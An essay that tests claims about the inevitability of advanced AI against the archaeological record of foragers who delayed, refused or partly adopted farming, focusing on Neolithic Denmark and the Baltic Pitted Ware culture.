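# Can a society decline a transformative technology? Foragers, farming and advanced AI

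## The claim that technology cannot be refused

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a largely fixed path and shapes society more than society shapes it. According to a version now common in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), nobody can refuse a sufficiently powerful technology, because someone else will adopt it and those who declined will have to follow or lose out. In AI policy, this becomes the race argument that restraint is futile or even dangerous because a rival will build the technology anyway.

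Farming is one of the few technologies with a large enough effect and a long enough record to test the claim. For most of the human past, everyone lived as foragers, mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering wild foods. Farming means relying substantially on domesticates, the plants and animals that human breeding or cultivation has changed genetically. It began around 10,000 BCE or somewhat later and now feeds nearly everyone. Yet some foraging peoples who knew of farming delayed it for centuries, adopted only part of it, or never adopted it. A few peoples descended from farmers returned to foraging.

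### The Mechanize essay and its critics

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) made one of the bluntest statements of the claim in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where people can put up barriers but only delay the water. In their view, people discover the "tech tree", the order in which one invention makes the next possible, rather than design it.

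Barnett and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence. The first is simultaneous invention, from which they conclude that an invention tends to arrive soon after its prerequisites do. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The second is that societies with no contact came to resemble one another. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated and terraced fields, cities on a grid, currency, tax officials and a monarch.

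The essay also deals with the obvious counterexamples. The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but it lost little by stopping because coal, oil and gas could do the same job. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and several states built them despite international efforts to prevent it. Barnett and colleagues accept human cloning as a real exception, but it has been feasible for only about one generation, and any competitive advantage from it would take decades or centuries to appear. They therefore limit their claim to technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", which they think people can delay or regulate but cannot forgo.

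*Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025) replied point by point; its title alludes to John Calvin's doctrine that God settles in advance who is saved. Drago observes that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts. The usual explanation, that they had no suitable draught animals, does not account for the absence of handcarts and wheelbarrows, which need none. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed a state. Drago rejects the answer that Mexico City has plenty of wheels today, because no evidence could refute a theory that says only that everything spreads eventually. Drago's example of successfully steering technology is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with fossil fuels.

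That last example is weaker than Drago suggests, because wind and coal are substitutes, and Barnett and colleagues already grant that people can choose among substitutes. The objection that the theory is irrefutable is stronger. If a failed ban confirms the theory, and a ban that holds shows only that the technology was unimportant or that too little time has passed, then no evidence could count against it. Barnett and colleagues could fix this by saying beforehand how long a refusal must last to count against the theory. They reasonably dismiss cloning as a counterexample because one generation is too short, but a thousand-year refusal would span about forty generations.

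The Aztec comparison also has a selection problem. It compares two farming empires and finds them alike, but any comparison between empires leaves out foragers, who in 1519 still held nearly all of Australia and a good part of North America. Simultaneous invention has a similar gap, since it bears on whether somebody will invent a technology but leaves open whether a particular people who know of it will use it.

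Other critics have examined how the claim serves those who make it. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared two essays from late 2024, one by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Both present the arrival of artificial general intelligence as historically inevitable, although the two firms compete and have reason to sound different. Two essays make a small sample, and a convenient claim may still be true. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, address the claim more directly. They argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society disagree much more about how history works than about the technology. They add that believing in the transformation creates pressure to get there first. If so, some of the competition that makes AI hard to refuse comes from the belief that nobody can refuse it.

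### Dafoe's mechanism

The political scientist Allan Dafoe published a more careful defence of determinism in 2015. Scholars of technology had mostly used the word as an insult, and Dafoe wanted to recover what was sound in it by separating the different claims made under that name. Some hold that technology develops by its own logic and carries people along, as writers such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner described. Others concern technology's effects on society. Dafoe, who by then directed frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described several of these in a February 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. "Technological politics" is the idea that people build their political aims into objects, as planners did when they gave Paris straight boulevards that made riots easier to suppress. "Technological momentum" is the idea that past investment makes change difficult,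 so a city that has spread out around the car will struggle to become walkable. Winner also wrote of societies drifting on a sea of unintended consequences, with nobody in command.

Constructivists, the historians and sociologists who study particular inventions closely, dispute this view. They find people arguing, choosing and changing their minds. Dafoe noticed that close studies tend to find choice while studies of centuries tend to find pattern, and thinks both can be right at their own scale.

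The long view did not explain why many free choices should add up to a fixed pattern. Dafoe proposes that competition is the reason, a theory he calls military–economic adaptationism. A new technology does not itself force anyone to use it, but once one group gains wealth or military strength from it, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose their resources to that group. Groups often adopt it without a fight because they foresee the threat. Dafoe's doctoral thesis adds the environment as a further constraint above competition, since a society that beats its rivals may still exhaust its land.

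Dafoe's main illustration is Japan. As Dafoe tells it, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and Japan then did without firearms for roughly two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steamships and cannon, and within a generation the Japanese had set out to learn all of the West's industrial techniques. Japan's refusal lasted a long time, then ended abruptly under the kind of pressure Dafoe describes. The timing depended heavily on geography. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that Japan had two hundred years because it was surrounded by sea, and that a people on the Asian steppe would never have had that long. Dafoe concedes that few other cases are as clear.

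Competition among groups is only one part of the claim that technology cannot be refused, which runs together three propositions that need different evidence:

- Universal adoption: every society able to use the technology ends up using it. Barnett and colleagues come close to this when they write that certain technological and social structures "must emerge at given developmental stages", whatever a culture prefers.
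- World adoption: somebody takes the technology up and it spreads over most of the world, whatever a few societies decide.
- Enforcement by competition: holdouts give in, or disappear, because adopters outproduce, outnumber or outfight them.

A single people that knew of farming and could have farmed, but did not for many generations, would be evidence against universal adoption. It would not be evidence against world adoption, and one people's history cannot show whether farming was bound to prevail worldwide in the long run. The evidence for enforcement is how refusals ended. Competition ended a refusal if farmers took the foragers' land, but not if the foragers lived beside farmers for centuries and then gave way because the climate changed. The race argument depends on world adoption and enforcement, but not on universal adoption. Nuclear weapons, for example, exist and give their owners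 an advantage, yet only nine states have them.

### What farming offered and what it cost

Lenton and Scheffer (2024), in *Spread of the cycles*, count at least six to ten independent origins of farming, all within the Holocene, the warm period that began about 9700 BCE. They note that farming then spread to many cultures but not to all. The earliest well-documented origin is the Fertile Crescent, an arc of land from the southern Levant through south-eastern Turkey to western Iran. By about 8000 BCE people there were growing wheat, barley, peas and lentils and keeping sheep and goats. Farmers domesticated rice and millet in China, maize and squash in Mexico, and potatoes and quinoa in the Andes, while New Guinea highlanders grew taro and bananas. Farming spread from the Fertile Crescent to Greece by about 6500 BCE and to Britain and southern Scandinavia around 4000 BCE. A region's Neolithic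 begins when farming arrives there, so its starting date varies widely from place to place.

Farming spread when farmers moved and brought their seed and animals with them, or when foragers learned it from farming neighbours. In most of Europe, migration mattered more. Ancient DNA shows that most of the first farmers' ancestry there came from Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, and in some regions the newcomers replaced most of the existing gene pool.

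Foragers knew that seeds grow before they took up farming. Natufian foragers at Jeftelik in western Syria were harvesting wild cereals around 12,000 BCE, several thousand years before domesticated ones appear. According to *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)*, they sometimes cut the stalks with sickles and probably more often plucked, uprooted or beat out the grain. *A systematic review of wild grass exploitation* describes the shift to cultivation in the Fertile Crescent as patchy and drawn-out, with people probably tending wild cereals for a long time before the plants became domesticated. Nobody had to choose between two complete ways of life at a single moment.

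The textbook reason for taking up farming is that it was a better way to get food. The economist Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, tested this by estimating how much food an hour of work brought in. Nobody can time a farmer of 8000 BCE, so Bowles used records of recent foragers and of recent farmers who worked with hand tools where land was plentiful, together with some archaeological evidence, and left out any data involving motor vehicles or firearms. For crops the calculation is

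c* = K f c μ / [H (p + s(1 + δd))]

K is the harvest in kilograms, H is the hours spent growing it, f is the fraction that remains edible after processing, and c is the calories per kilogram. In the denominator, p adds the hours of husking and grinding for each hour in the field, and s adds the work spent on grain that later rotted or was needed for seed. A farmer who depends on two crops can lose a whole year's food at once, so μ reduces the yield slightly to account for that risk. Because the work comes months before the meal, δ (a yearly discount rate) and d (the delay as a fraction of a year) give it more weight.

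Without the corrections for risk and delay, cultivated cereals returned 1,041 kilocalories per hour of total labour and wild foods 1,662, so farmers got 63 percent of what foragers did. With the corrections, they got 58 or 59 percent. The foraging estimates are few and scattered, and although a rank test found the gap significant at the 0.005 level, an ordinary comparison of means reached only 0.078, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. The finding that farmers got less is safer, because most of the known biases favour them. Recent farmers have metal axes and far better crops. People can eat 46 percent of a harvest of wild einkorn, an ancestral wheat, compared with 76 percent of the modern domesticated kind. Recent foragers live mostly on land that farmers did not want. One bias favours the foragers, since early farmers may have had more land to choose from, and Bowles raised the crop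 yields by about 8 percent to allow for it.

Bowles explains why foragers might still farm a little by separating the return on an average hour of work from the return on the marginal hour. A forager who plants a small plot gives up only the least rewarding foraging, such as the long walk for poor seeds, and a little cultivation can easily beat that. As the plot grows, the forager has to give up better foraging to work poorer and more distant ground, until more farming is no longer worthwhile. Many foragers should therefore have grown a few crops and stopped there, and archaeologists do find mixed economies that lasted for very long periods. Bowles's figures do not explain why anyone went on to farm nearly full-time. The suggested explanation is social. Settled mothers could raise children at closer intervals, so farming groups grew, and stored grain and livestock were worth stealing, so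 farmers had reason to arm themselves. Larger and better-armed groups then pushed into their neighbours' land.

Lenton and Scheffer describe how population growth could trap people in farming. While wild food can still support the population, a shift into farming is reversible, and some societies did reverse it. Once the population exceeds what foraging in that landscape could feed, people cannot go back unless many of them starve, leave or have fewer children.

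In the 1980s, researchers studying skeletons found that people in many regions became shorter and showed more signs of bone disease after they took up farming. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that later work has largely confirmed this, though height held steady or briefly rose in a few places. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) measured 407 adult skeletons from foraging and farming populations in Central and Southeast Europe. They found that growth was impaired among the early farmers and took about 6,000 years to recover.

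A short skeleton does not by itself prove a poor diet. Bowles, writing in New Scientist (2011), pointed out that early farmers may have been sickly because they lived packed together with one another and their animals, however well their fields yielded. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* suggests another possible cause in the central Mediterranean, where early farmers were smaller and also had more children, so their bodies may have put energy into reproduction instead of growth. In either case a population could expand while its members did worse, and Dafoe gives farming as an example of a trend that probably lowered the median person's health and welfare for thousands of years.

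The benefits of early farming came slowly, and they went more to populations than to the households doing the work. Foragers who ignored it may have lost nothing in their lifetimes. Long refusals of farming are strong evidence against the view that every society must pass through the same stages, but weaker evidence against Mechanize's narrower claim about technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages. Whether AI resembles early farming in this respect is a separate question. The slow benefits also mean that competition from farming societies has to explain most of farming's spread. If the first farmers did not eat better for their labour, their numbers and weapons must account for much of it.

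### How archaeologists recognise a refusal

Absence is hard to establish from archaeological remains. A claim that some people declined farming rests on several kinds of evidence, each of which misses different things.

Dates come mostly from radiocarbon. Living things take in carbon-14, which halves about every 5,730 years after they die, so a laboratory can estimate age from the amount left and correct it against tree rings and similar records. Two kinds of error can mislead researchers about when foragers and farmers met. A cereal grain can slip down a worm burrow into a much older forager layer, so careful excavators date the grain itself and not the charcoal beside it. People who eat a lot of seafood also take in old carbon from the ocean, which makes their bones appear several centuries older than they are. If this is corrected badly, neighbours who lived at the same time can seem to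 have lived at different times.

Seeds and bones show what people grew, gathered, herded and hunted. According to *Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution*, knowledge of early farmers' food rests largely on butchery waste and on plants preserved by charring or wet ground. Domesticated cereals are recognisable by their ears, which keep the ripe grain where wild ears shatter, and domestic cattle and pigs are usually smaller than their wild relatives. Larger grains and the weeds of ploughed or hoed soil can point to cultivation before the ears had changed. A lack of grain is weaker evidence that people did not farm than a lack of cattle bones is that they did not herd, because unburnt grain rots unless the ground is waterlogged.

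Human bone keeps a chemical record of diet. Carbon and nitrogen each have heavier and lighter stable forms, called isotopes, and foods contain them in different proportions. Seafood, maize and millet raise the share of heavy carbon in bone, and the share of heavy nitrogen rises with each step up the food chain. The bone of someone who lived on fish and seal therefore has quite different isotope ratios from that of someone who lived on barley and mutton. These ratios average a decade or more of meals and reflect protein much better than starch, so a modest amount of porridge can go undetected. Wild deer and domestic cattle may also leave much the same ratios.

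Unglazed pots absorb fat, and chemists can often tell whether the residue came from milk, from beef or mutton, or from fish. This matters because pottery often arrived with farming. Foragers who got the idea of pots from farmers and kept boiling fish in them had adopted one part of the farming way of life and left the rest.

Ancient DNA from graves can show whether the first farmers in a valley descended from its last foragers or came from somewhere else, which other evidence could seldom settle. It is the best guide to whether a refusal to farm ended because the foragers changed their minds or because the population changed. It does not show how people lived, however, and a person with wholly forager ancestry may have kept sheep.

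Four questions apply to every case. The first is whether the people knew of farming. Imported axes, stray bones of domestic animals and marriages between foragers and farmers all suggest that they did. The second is whether they could have farmed. The best sign is that somebody later grew the same crops on the same ground, as long as the climate had not changed in between. The third is what they did instead, and for how long. The fourth is whether that ended through their own decision, incoming farmers, a change in the environment or conquest. The answers separate delay (taking farming up late) from refusal (not taking it up), partial adoption (using some of its elements) and reversal (giving it up after having had it). People who had never heard of farming, or who lived where no available crop would grow, did not refuse it.

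The four questions do not cover people's reasons for going without a technology, which nobody can know for most of prehistory. A camp without cattle bones shows that its people did not eat cattle there. They may have despised herding, found it too much work, or tried it once and lost the animals to disease, and all of these would leave the same remains. Restraint, meaning knowingly leaving a usable technology alone, must therefore be inferred from evidence that people knew about the technology and could have adopted it, but went without it for a long time. Reasons in people's own words survive only from the last few centuries, usually recorded by outsiders, many of whom wanted the land.

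## Denmark: a thousand years beside farmers

Farming crossed central Europe quickly and then stopped short of the Baltic. Farmers of the Linear Pottery culture reached northern Germany around 5500 BCE. In *The Origin of Agriculture in Denmark* (1985), Peter Rowley-Conwy compared the dates of their settlements. Those in Hungary and northern Germany are 1,000 kilometres apart but too close in age for radiocarbon dating to show which came first. Farming then took about 1,300 radiocarbon years (nearer 1,500 calendar years) to spread the next 250 kilometres to the Baltic coast. Denmark had no farmers until around 3950 BCE.

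Until then its people were foragers. Archaeologists call their culture Ertebølle, after the site of a shell heap in Jutland, the Danish mainland, and date it to about 5450 to 3950 BCE. Rising seas had broken much of the country into islands, so nobody lived far from salt water. People fished with nets, hooks and traps, travelled in dugout canoes, gathered oysters, and hunted seals, deer and wild boar. Isotopes in their bones show that most of their protein came from the sea. The larger coastal settlements may have housed several families all year, although *The effects of Mid-Holocene foragers on the European oyster in Denmark* (2024) follows the common view that people moved with the seasons and kept returning to the same places.

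### What the foragers knew of farming

Imported axes are the best-known sign of contact, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Farmers to the south made adzes with a drilled hole for the handle, from stone found only in farming country, and some reached Denmark. Rowley-Conwy, in *Foragers and Farmers in Mesolithic/Neolithic Europe, 5500-3900 cal BC* (2014), doubts that their owners thought them special. Nobody copied them in local stone, and people used them until they broke, then reworked them. If the adzes passed from camp to camp, the last owner may never have heard of the people who made them.

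Milk is better evidence because it spoils quickly. In *The impact of farming on prehistoric culinary practices throughout Northern Europe*, Lucquin, Robson and colleagues (2023) analysed residues from more than 1,000 pots found between the Netherlands and the Baltic countries. The carbon isotopes of the two main fatty acids differ more in milk than in most other fats. Of 214 Ertebølle pots, 22 percent fell within the dairy range. Fat from wild deer can come close to that range, but some pots also met a stricter limit. Ertebølle sites have no convincing remains of domestic animals except dogs, so Lucquin and colleagues conclude that the foragers regularly obtained dairy food from farmers, most likely in fermented form. The foragers therefore presumably knew something about cattle. However, few Ertebølle pots are older than about 4700 BCE, so the residues cover only the later half of the period.

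Goods also travelled south. Linear Pottery sites contain forager arrowheads and fragments of a forager type of bow, and farmers in Poland buried men with antler axes of a design that probably came from the foragers. The Ertebølle people learned pottery from other foragers further east, not from the farmers. Rowley-Conwy asks what the farmers had that the foragers wanted, and answers "not very much". Archaeologists had often compared the contact to colonial encounters, in which steel and firearms impressed people who had neither. In northern Europe around 5000 BCE, both sides used stone, bone and wood, and the foragers probably had the better bows and boats.

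The evidence that the Ertebølle people farmed is weak. Some archaeologists have argued that they farmed a little, largely because some cattle bones looked too small to be aurochs, the wild ox of Europe. But Rowley-Conwy showed that aurochs cows and domestic bulls overlap in size. Ertebølle sites contain many bones large enough to be wild bulls but none small enough to be domestic cows, so the bones in between are almost certainly from wild cows. The best remaining candidates for domestic cattle came from Rosenhof, on the German Baltic coast, but later laboratory tests identified them as aurochs too. The evidence for crops is also weak. One potsherd from Rosenhof bears the imprint of a cereal grain, but it lay in the same layer as pots imported from farmers, and archaeologists have found no charred grain in a secure Ertebølle layer.

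### Whether they could have farmed

Danish soils are light and fertile, and the people who arrived around 3950 BCE farmed them at once. According to Gron and Sørensen's *Cultural and economic negotiation* (2018), the first farms stood on easily worked ground inland, where few foragers had lived. Plough marks under burial mounds suggest that farmers ploughed from the start. Nitrogen isotopes in charred grain from Stensborg in Sweden show that they manured some crops within a few centuries. They also managed their cattle so that calves were born throughout the year.

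The climate may have been less suitable for farming before 4000 BCE. Bonsall, Anderson and Macklin suggest that drier winters then made it easier to grow cereals across north-western Europe, and *Climate induced human demographic and cultural change in northern Europe* (Warden, Moros and colleagues, 2017) also links the arrival of farming to climate. Other studies have not confirmed the effect. Denmark was at its warmest between about 5550 and 4050 BCE, before farming arrived, and farmers 250 kilometres to the south were growing cereals throughout the delay. A change in climate might help explain why farming came in 3950 BCE and not two centuries earlier, but it is a poor explanation for most of the wait.

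Lack of skill may also have kept the Ertebølle people from farming. Lucquin and colleagues doubt that foragers could have learned to farm without marrying into farming families. Yet the Ainu, foragers of northern Japan, grew millet for beer, and several foraging peoples in North America grew tobacco. The Ertebølle people had themselves learned pottery from neighbours without, as far as their DNA shows, marrying them in any numbers. They could easily have grown a plot of barley beside a coastal settlement. Cattle would have been harder, because a herd would have had to cross hundreds of kilometres of dense forest and would then have restricted people who lived by moving between hunting and fishing grounds.

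### Why the border held

The long halt needs two explanations, because the foragers did not take up farming and the farmers did not move north.

Rich coastal food is a good explanation for why Denmark's foragers went so long without farming. In *Marine resource abundance drove pre-agricultural population increase in Stone Age Scandinavia*, Lewis, Ryves and colleagues (2020) measured the remains of algae, shellfish and other organisms in sediment cores from the Danish coast, and used 231 radiocarbon dates on oyster shells to track how much people were gathering. The sea was especially productive from about 5650 to 5150 BCE and again from about 4450 to 3950 BCE. During the second period the human population grew roughly fourfold without farming, judging by the number of dated remains. The records may be misaligned by about 200 years, so they cannot show whether the sea's productivity or the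 population rose first. But a population that could quadruple on fish and oysters was under little pressure to plant barley, and Bowles's figures suggest that planting it would have yielded less food per hour of work.

The cores do not support Rowley-Conwy's 1985 proposal that a food shortage ended the delay. In his account, sea level fell, oysters declined, and the foragers turned to the farming they had long known about. But marine production stayed high until farming arrived, and in several records until about 3050 BCE, although soil washing off the new fields may have boosted the later production.

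Social explanations differ on whether status drew foragers towards farming or away from it. The archaeologist Marek Zvelebil argued that imported goods brought prestige, so foragers competed for them and unsettled their own society until it was ready for farming. Rowley-Conwy objects that prestige goods lose value as they become common, as shells and beads did in colonial New Guinea and Virginia. Gron and Sørensen describe how status discouraged farming among the Penan, foragers in Borneo whose farming neighbours urged them to grow rice. Some tried it, but left the fields shortly before harvest to hunt pigs, which carried more prestige, and never came back for the crop. They wanted marriage ties and goods from the farmers. The case shows that people can know a technology well, try it, and still prefer what they already do, though it proves nothing about Denmark.

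The evidence does not show why farmers stayed out. A dense coastal population that was used to fighting may have been able to defend its territory. The farmers may also not have needed the land, if their numbers were not growing or if they fed more people by working their own fields harder.

The best-known framework for the arrival of farming is the "availability" model, which Zvelebil and Rowley-Conwy published in 1984. It divides the process into phases by how much people relied on domesticates. *A view from Doggerland* puts domesticates at less than 5 percent of the total in the availability phase, when farming is within reach but foragers hardly use it. The share is 5 to 50 percent in the substitution phase and more than half in the consolidation phase. The model allowed the availability phase to last a thousand years, which was a useful corrective when many archaeologists assumed that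 foragers would adopt farming as soon as they met it. But it describes the delay without explaining it. Amkreutz criticises its assumption that substitution must be short because people cannot keep up two demanding ways of life at once, and points to a much longer overlap around the lower Rhine.

Denmark's phases are most naturally interpreted as one people slowly changing how it lived, and until recently most archaeologists interpreted them that way. The encyclopedia article *Pitted Ware and Related Cultures of Neolithic Northern Europe* reports as the majority view that local foragers took up farming after long contact with farmers to the south. Rowley-Conwy held a version of this view in 1985, but by 2004 he called the transition "rapid and probably traumatic".

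### A hundred genomes

*100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) largely settled who the first farmers were. The team sequenced DNA from 100 skeletons spanning about 7,300 years, from the earliest known Dane to the Bronze Age. They compared it with carbon and nitrogen isotopes for diet, strontium isotopes for movement between regions, and a pollen record from Lake Højby on the island of Zealand.

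For about 4,500 years the foragers of Denmark were genetically one population. Their tools changed and they took up pottery without any detectable arrival of newcomers. Around 3950 BCE, ancestry, diet and vegetation all changed together. The earliest sampled person with Anatolian ancestry is a woman from a bog at Viksø, who died between about 3946 and 3768 BCE. People began to get their protein from the land instead of the sea. At Lake Højby, farmers cleared the old forest of lime, elm and oak, and birch and hazel replaced it. By about 3700 BCE the area had become open grassland for a time.

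The farmers who came to Denmark had between 10 and 35 percent forager ancestry, among the highest shares in any early European farmers. Most of this ancestry came from foragers elsewhere in Europe, and the mixing had often taken place before the farmers reached Denmark. Ancestry from the Danish foragers appears in only some of the farmers, at less than about 10 percent, and mostly after about 3450 BCE.

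At least one local man did change his way of life. Dragsholm Man, who died between about 3997 and 3714 BCE, had forager ancestry, but he ate a farmer's diet and was buried with farmers' grave goods. Another person with forager ancestry chewed a lump of birch pitch on the island of Lolland at about the same time or a little later, so foragers survived alongside the farmers for decades, perhaps centuries. How they disappeared is unknown.

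These results badly weaken the view that the Ertebølle people chose to become farmers. Gron and Sørensen proposed in 2018 that foragers and farmers lived side by side until about 3700 BCE, trading objects and ideas, and they expected future DNA work to show that the two groups mixed. They may be right about the coexistence, but in Denmark the mixing was slight. Some local conversion to farming is still possible. Most of the sampled skeletons come from eastern Denmark, where bone survives better, whereas the strongest signs of continuity come from northern Jutland, where people went on using the old shell heaps. Converts who left few descendants would also be hard to find in later genomes.

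Continuity in cooking does not support the older view either. Across northern Europe, Lucquin and colleagues found traces of fish or other aquatic food in 42 percent of pots from before farming arrived and 41 percent of pots from after. They suggest that incoming farmers learned to fish these waters from the foragers. If so, the farmers took up part of the foragers' way of life, even though the foragers adopted almost nothing from them.

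*Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues, 2025) suggests a slower transition. The team adapted equations that ecologists use for competing species and fitted them to 102 radiocarbon dates from Denmark. In the model, farmers took about 460 years to outnumber foragers, who lasted about 735 years on average, counting from a century before the earliest farming date. Some foragers remained at the end of more than half of the accepted runs. The model relies on excavators' labels for the dates, so some of the late "foragers" may have been farmers camping at the coast. It also can't show whether the foragers could have lasted indefinitely, because the team fitted only outcomes in which the farmers survived.

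The first farmers' culture lasted about a thousand years. From around 2850 BCE, a new culture that buried its dead in single graves under round mounds spread across Jutland, and by about 2650 BCE its people carried ancestry from the steppe north of the Black Sea. Allentoft and colleagues estimate that later Danes drew 60 to 85 percent of their ancestry from the steppe and only 3 to 18 percent from the earlier Scandinavian farmers. Plague and population decline may have already weakened those farmers. The newcomers also farmed, so farming continued in Denmark although little of the earlier farmers' ancestry survived.

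Denmark adopted farming late, but most of the Ertebølle people who lived there refused it altogether. They knew of farming for at least their last seven centuries or so and lived on land that suited it, which is strong evidence against universal adoption. Jutland joins Germany by land, so they had no ocean to shelter them, as Japan had under the Tokugawa. A rich coast, a dense population and neighbours with no better weapons than their own protected them for more than a millennium. They could decline to farm only while farmers stayed off their land, which fits enforcement by competition, although nobody knows whether violence, disease or simply being outnumbered ended their way of life.

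## The Baltic coast: seal hunters after the farmers withdrew

Farmers reached Denmark and the coast further up the Baltic at about the same time, around 4000 BCE. In Denmark the foragers then vanished, but further up the Baltic the farmers withdrew southwards after some 700 years. People who lived mainly by hunting seals then held that coast for a thousand years.

The farmers belonged to the Funnel Beaker culture, which is named for its flared pots and includes Denmark's first farmers. *Maritime Hunter-Gatherers Adopt Cultivation at the Farming Extreme of Northern Europe* (Vanhanen, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2019) describes the culture's northernmost settlements, around Lake Mälaren in east-central Sweden. People there grew cereals, kept livestock and used milk. They were leaving the region by about 3300 BCE.

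The Pitted Ware culture replaced the farmers. Archaeologists named it after the small pits pressed into its pottery, and date it to about 3300 to 2300 BCE. It spread along the northern Baltic shore and the islands, and eventually as far west as Denmark and southern Norway. Its people lived in huts by the sea, stayed at their main camps for much of the year, and ate seal, fish and seabirds. Seal bones are so common at their sites that some archaeologists have called the people "hard-core sealers".

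### Farmers who went back to hunting?

Because hunters followed farmers in the same region, popular accounts often describe the Pitted Ware people as farmers who went back to hunting, which would make them a clear case of reversal. Similarly, some archaeologists thought that a single population on Gotland, a large Baltic island, raised animals and crops in some seasons and hunted seals in others.

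Ancient DNA contradicts both ideas. In *Ancestry, admixture, and pathogens in contemporaneous Neolithic farmers and foragers*, Fraser, Sanchez-Quinto and colleagues (2026) compared six people from Ansarve, the only confirmed Funnel Beaker stone tomb on Gotland, with nineteen from three Pitted Ware cemeteries. The Ansarve group descended mainly from the farmers who had spread across Europe from Anatolia, while the Pitted Ware group descended mainly from Scandinavia's earlier foragers. The two groups shared the island for more than 500 years from about 3300 BCE, and after about 2700 BCE only the foragers remained.

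The foragers did have farmer ancestry, more than the "slight" share that earlier work reported. In one model, 31 to 36 percent of their ancestry came from a population like the Ansarve farmers. But those farmers were themselves part forager, about 38 percent in the best-preserved genome, so perhaps a fifth of the Pitted Ware people's ancestry went back to Anatolia. Most of the mixing happened before the Pitted Ware people reached Gotland. Five of the nineteen had more recent farmer ancestors, whom their families could have met on the island. Yet a search for relatives as distant as the seventh degree found none between the two groups. It could have missed some, because there was only one farmers' tomb to sample.

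A larger gap is that the Pitted Ware genomes come almost entirely from Gotland, and none come from Mälaren, the region where farming had stopped. Some farmers there may have stayed and joined the foragers, and their descendants could look much like the people buried on Gotland.

Still, the Mälaren region had foragers all along. Throughout the farming period, people in the archipelago north-east of the lake used pottery influenced by the farmers' pottery, but archaeologists have found no crops or domestic animals at their sites. Vanhanen and colleagues think the Pitted Ware culture probably grew out of contact between farmers, local foragers and foragers from across the Baltic. If so, most Pitted Ware people came from families that had known about farming for centuries without depending on it.

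The Danish island of Zealand, a few centuries later, is a better candidate for reversal. Johannsen, Laabs and colleagues (2024), in *Subsistence and population development from the Middle Neolithic B*, report that large settlements disappeared there before about 2350 BCE, forest grew back and hunting arrowheads became common, although people kept some Funnel Beaker traditions. Archaeologists have interpreted this as a partial return to foraging, and some call the wider trend "de-Neolithisation". The evidence is indirect, since forest also grows back when there are fewer farmers.

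### A forager among farmers

A few people crossed between the two ways of life. In 1915 peat cutters at Vittrup, in north-west Denmark, found a man's smashed skull, his jaw, two leg bones and a wooden club. *Vittrup Man* (Fischer, Sjögren and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs much of his life from these remains. He died between about 3300 and 3100 BCE, probably in his thirties, after at least eight blows to the head. His DNA matches that of the earlier foragers of Norway and Sweden, and the team found no significant farmer ancestry.

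Strontium and oxygen isotopes in his teeth show that he grew up somewhere colder, probably on the Scandinavian Peninsula. He ate a lot of seafood as a small child. The team cut the root of a wisdom tooth into slices, each covering about half a year of his teens. Late in his teens his diet changed from a fisher's to a farmer's, and it stayed that way until he died. The tartar on his teeth contained protein from sheep or goat, and from seal, whale and cod.

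Fischer and colleagues offer two explanations. He may have come as a trader in Danish flint, which northern foragers valued, and settled among the farmers as an equal. Or the farmers may have captured him and put him to work. They think he was probably sacrificed, since farmers of the time left many people, animals and valuables in bogs, but this does not settle which explanation is right. In either case, someone raised as a forager could live as farmers did within a few years, which counts against the idea that foragers did not farm only because they could not learn how.

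Such moves left more trace among the foragers than among the farmers. Seersholm, Sjögren and colleagues (2024), in *Repeated plague infections across six generations of Neolithic Farmers*, sequenced DNA from 108 people buried in Scandinavian tombs, most of them in Falbygden, an inland farming district of western Sweden. Only two had much recent forager ancestry. One, a woman, had a forager parent and a farmer parent, and the other had about one-third forager ancestry. Both lived near the end of the Funnel Beaker period, when the social boundary between the two groups may have been weakening.

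### Barley on small islands

The Pitted Ware people had cereals. Vanhanen and colleagues list 30 grains radiocarbon-dated to between about 3300 and 2300 BCE, from 11 sites in the northern Baltic. Barley was the most common crop, and there was some wheat. Several grains come from Åland, an archipelago between Sweden and Finland that Pitted Ware groups reached by crossing about 70 kilometres of open sea. Its islands were then at most 10 kilometres across, and nobody is known to have farmed them before.

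Archaeologists disagree about whether these people grew the grain or traded for it. One argument for growing is that there was probably little trade to bring it. After 3300 BCE the nearest Funnel Beaker farmers were at Alvastra, about 370 kilometres from Åland, and imports of southern flint had dwindled. At Sittesta, on the Swedish coast, excavators also found pieces of the central stem of barley ears. People usually removed this stem before transporting grain, so its presence suggests a local harvest.

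The case for trade is stronger after 2800 BCE, when a new farming people, the Corded Ware culture, settled nearby. But archaeologists have found very little grain at Corded Ware sites either. Local grain growing is therefore likely on the Swedish mainland. It is plausible but less certain on Åland, because nobody has yet found threshing waste there.

Whoever grew the cereal, it was a small part of the diet. Human bones, animal bones and fats in the pots all point to food from the sea. Vanhanen and colleagues suggest that barley was for feasts, as pork seems to have been. At Ajvide on Gotland, mourners laid 32 pig jaws at the feet of a seven-year-old child. At Korsnäs, on the Swedish coast, there were many pig bones in the ground, but isotopes from the people buried there show a marine diet. The barley may also have been used to make beer, but nobody has tested for it.

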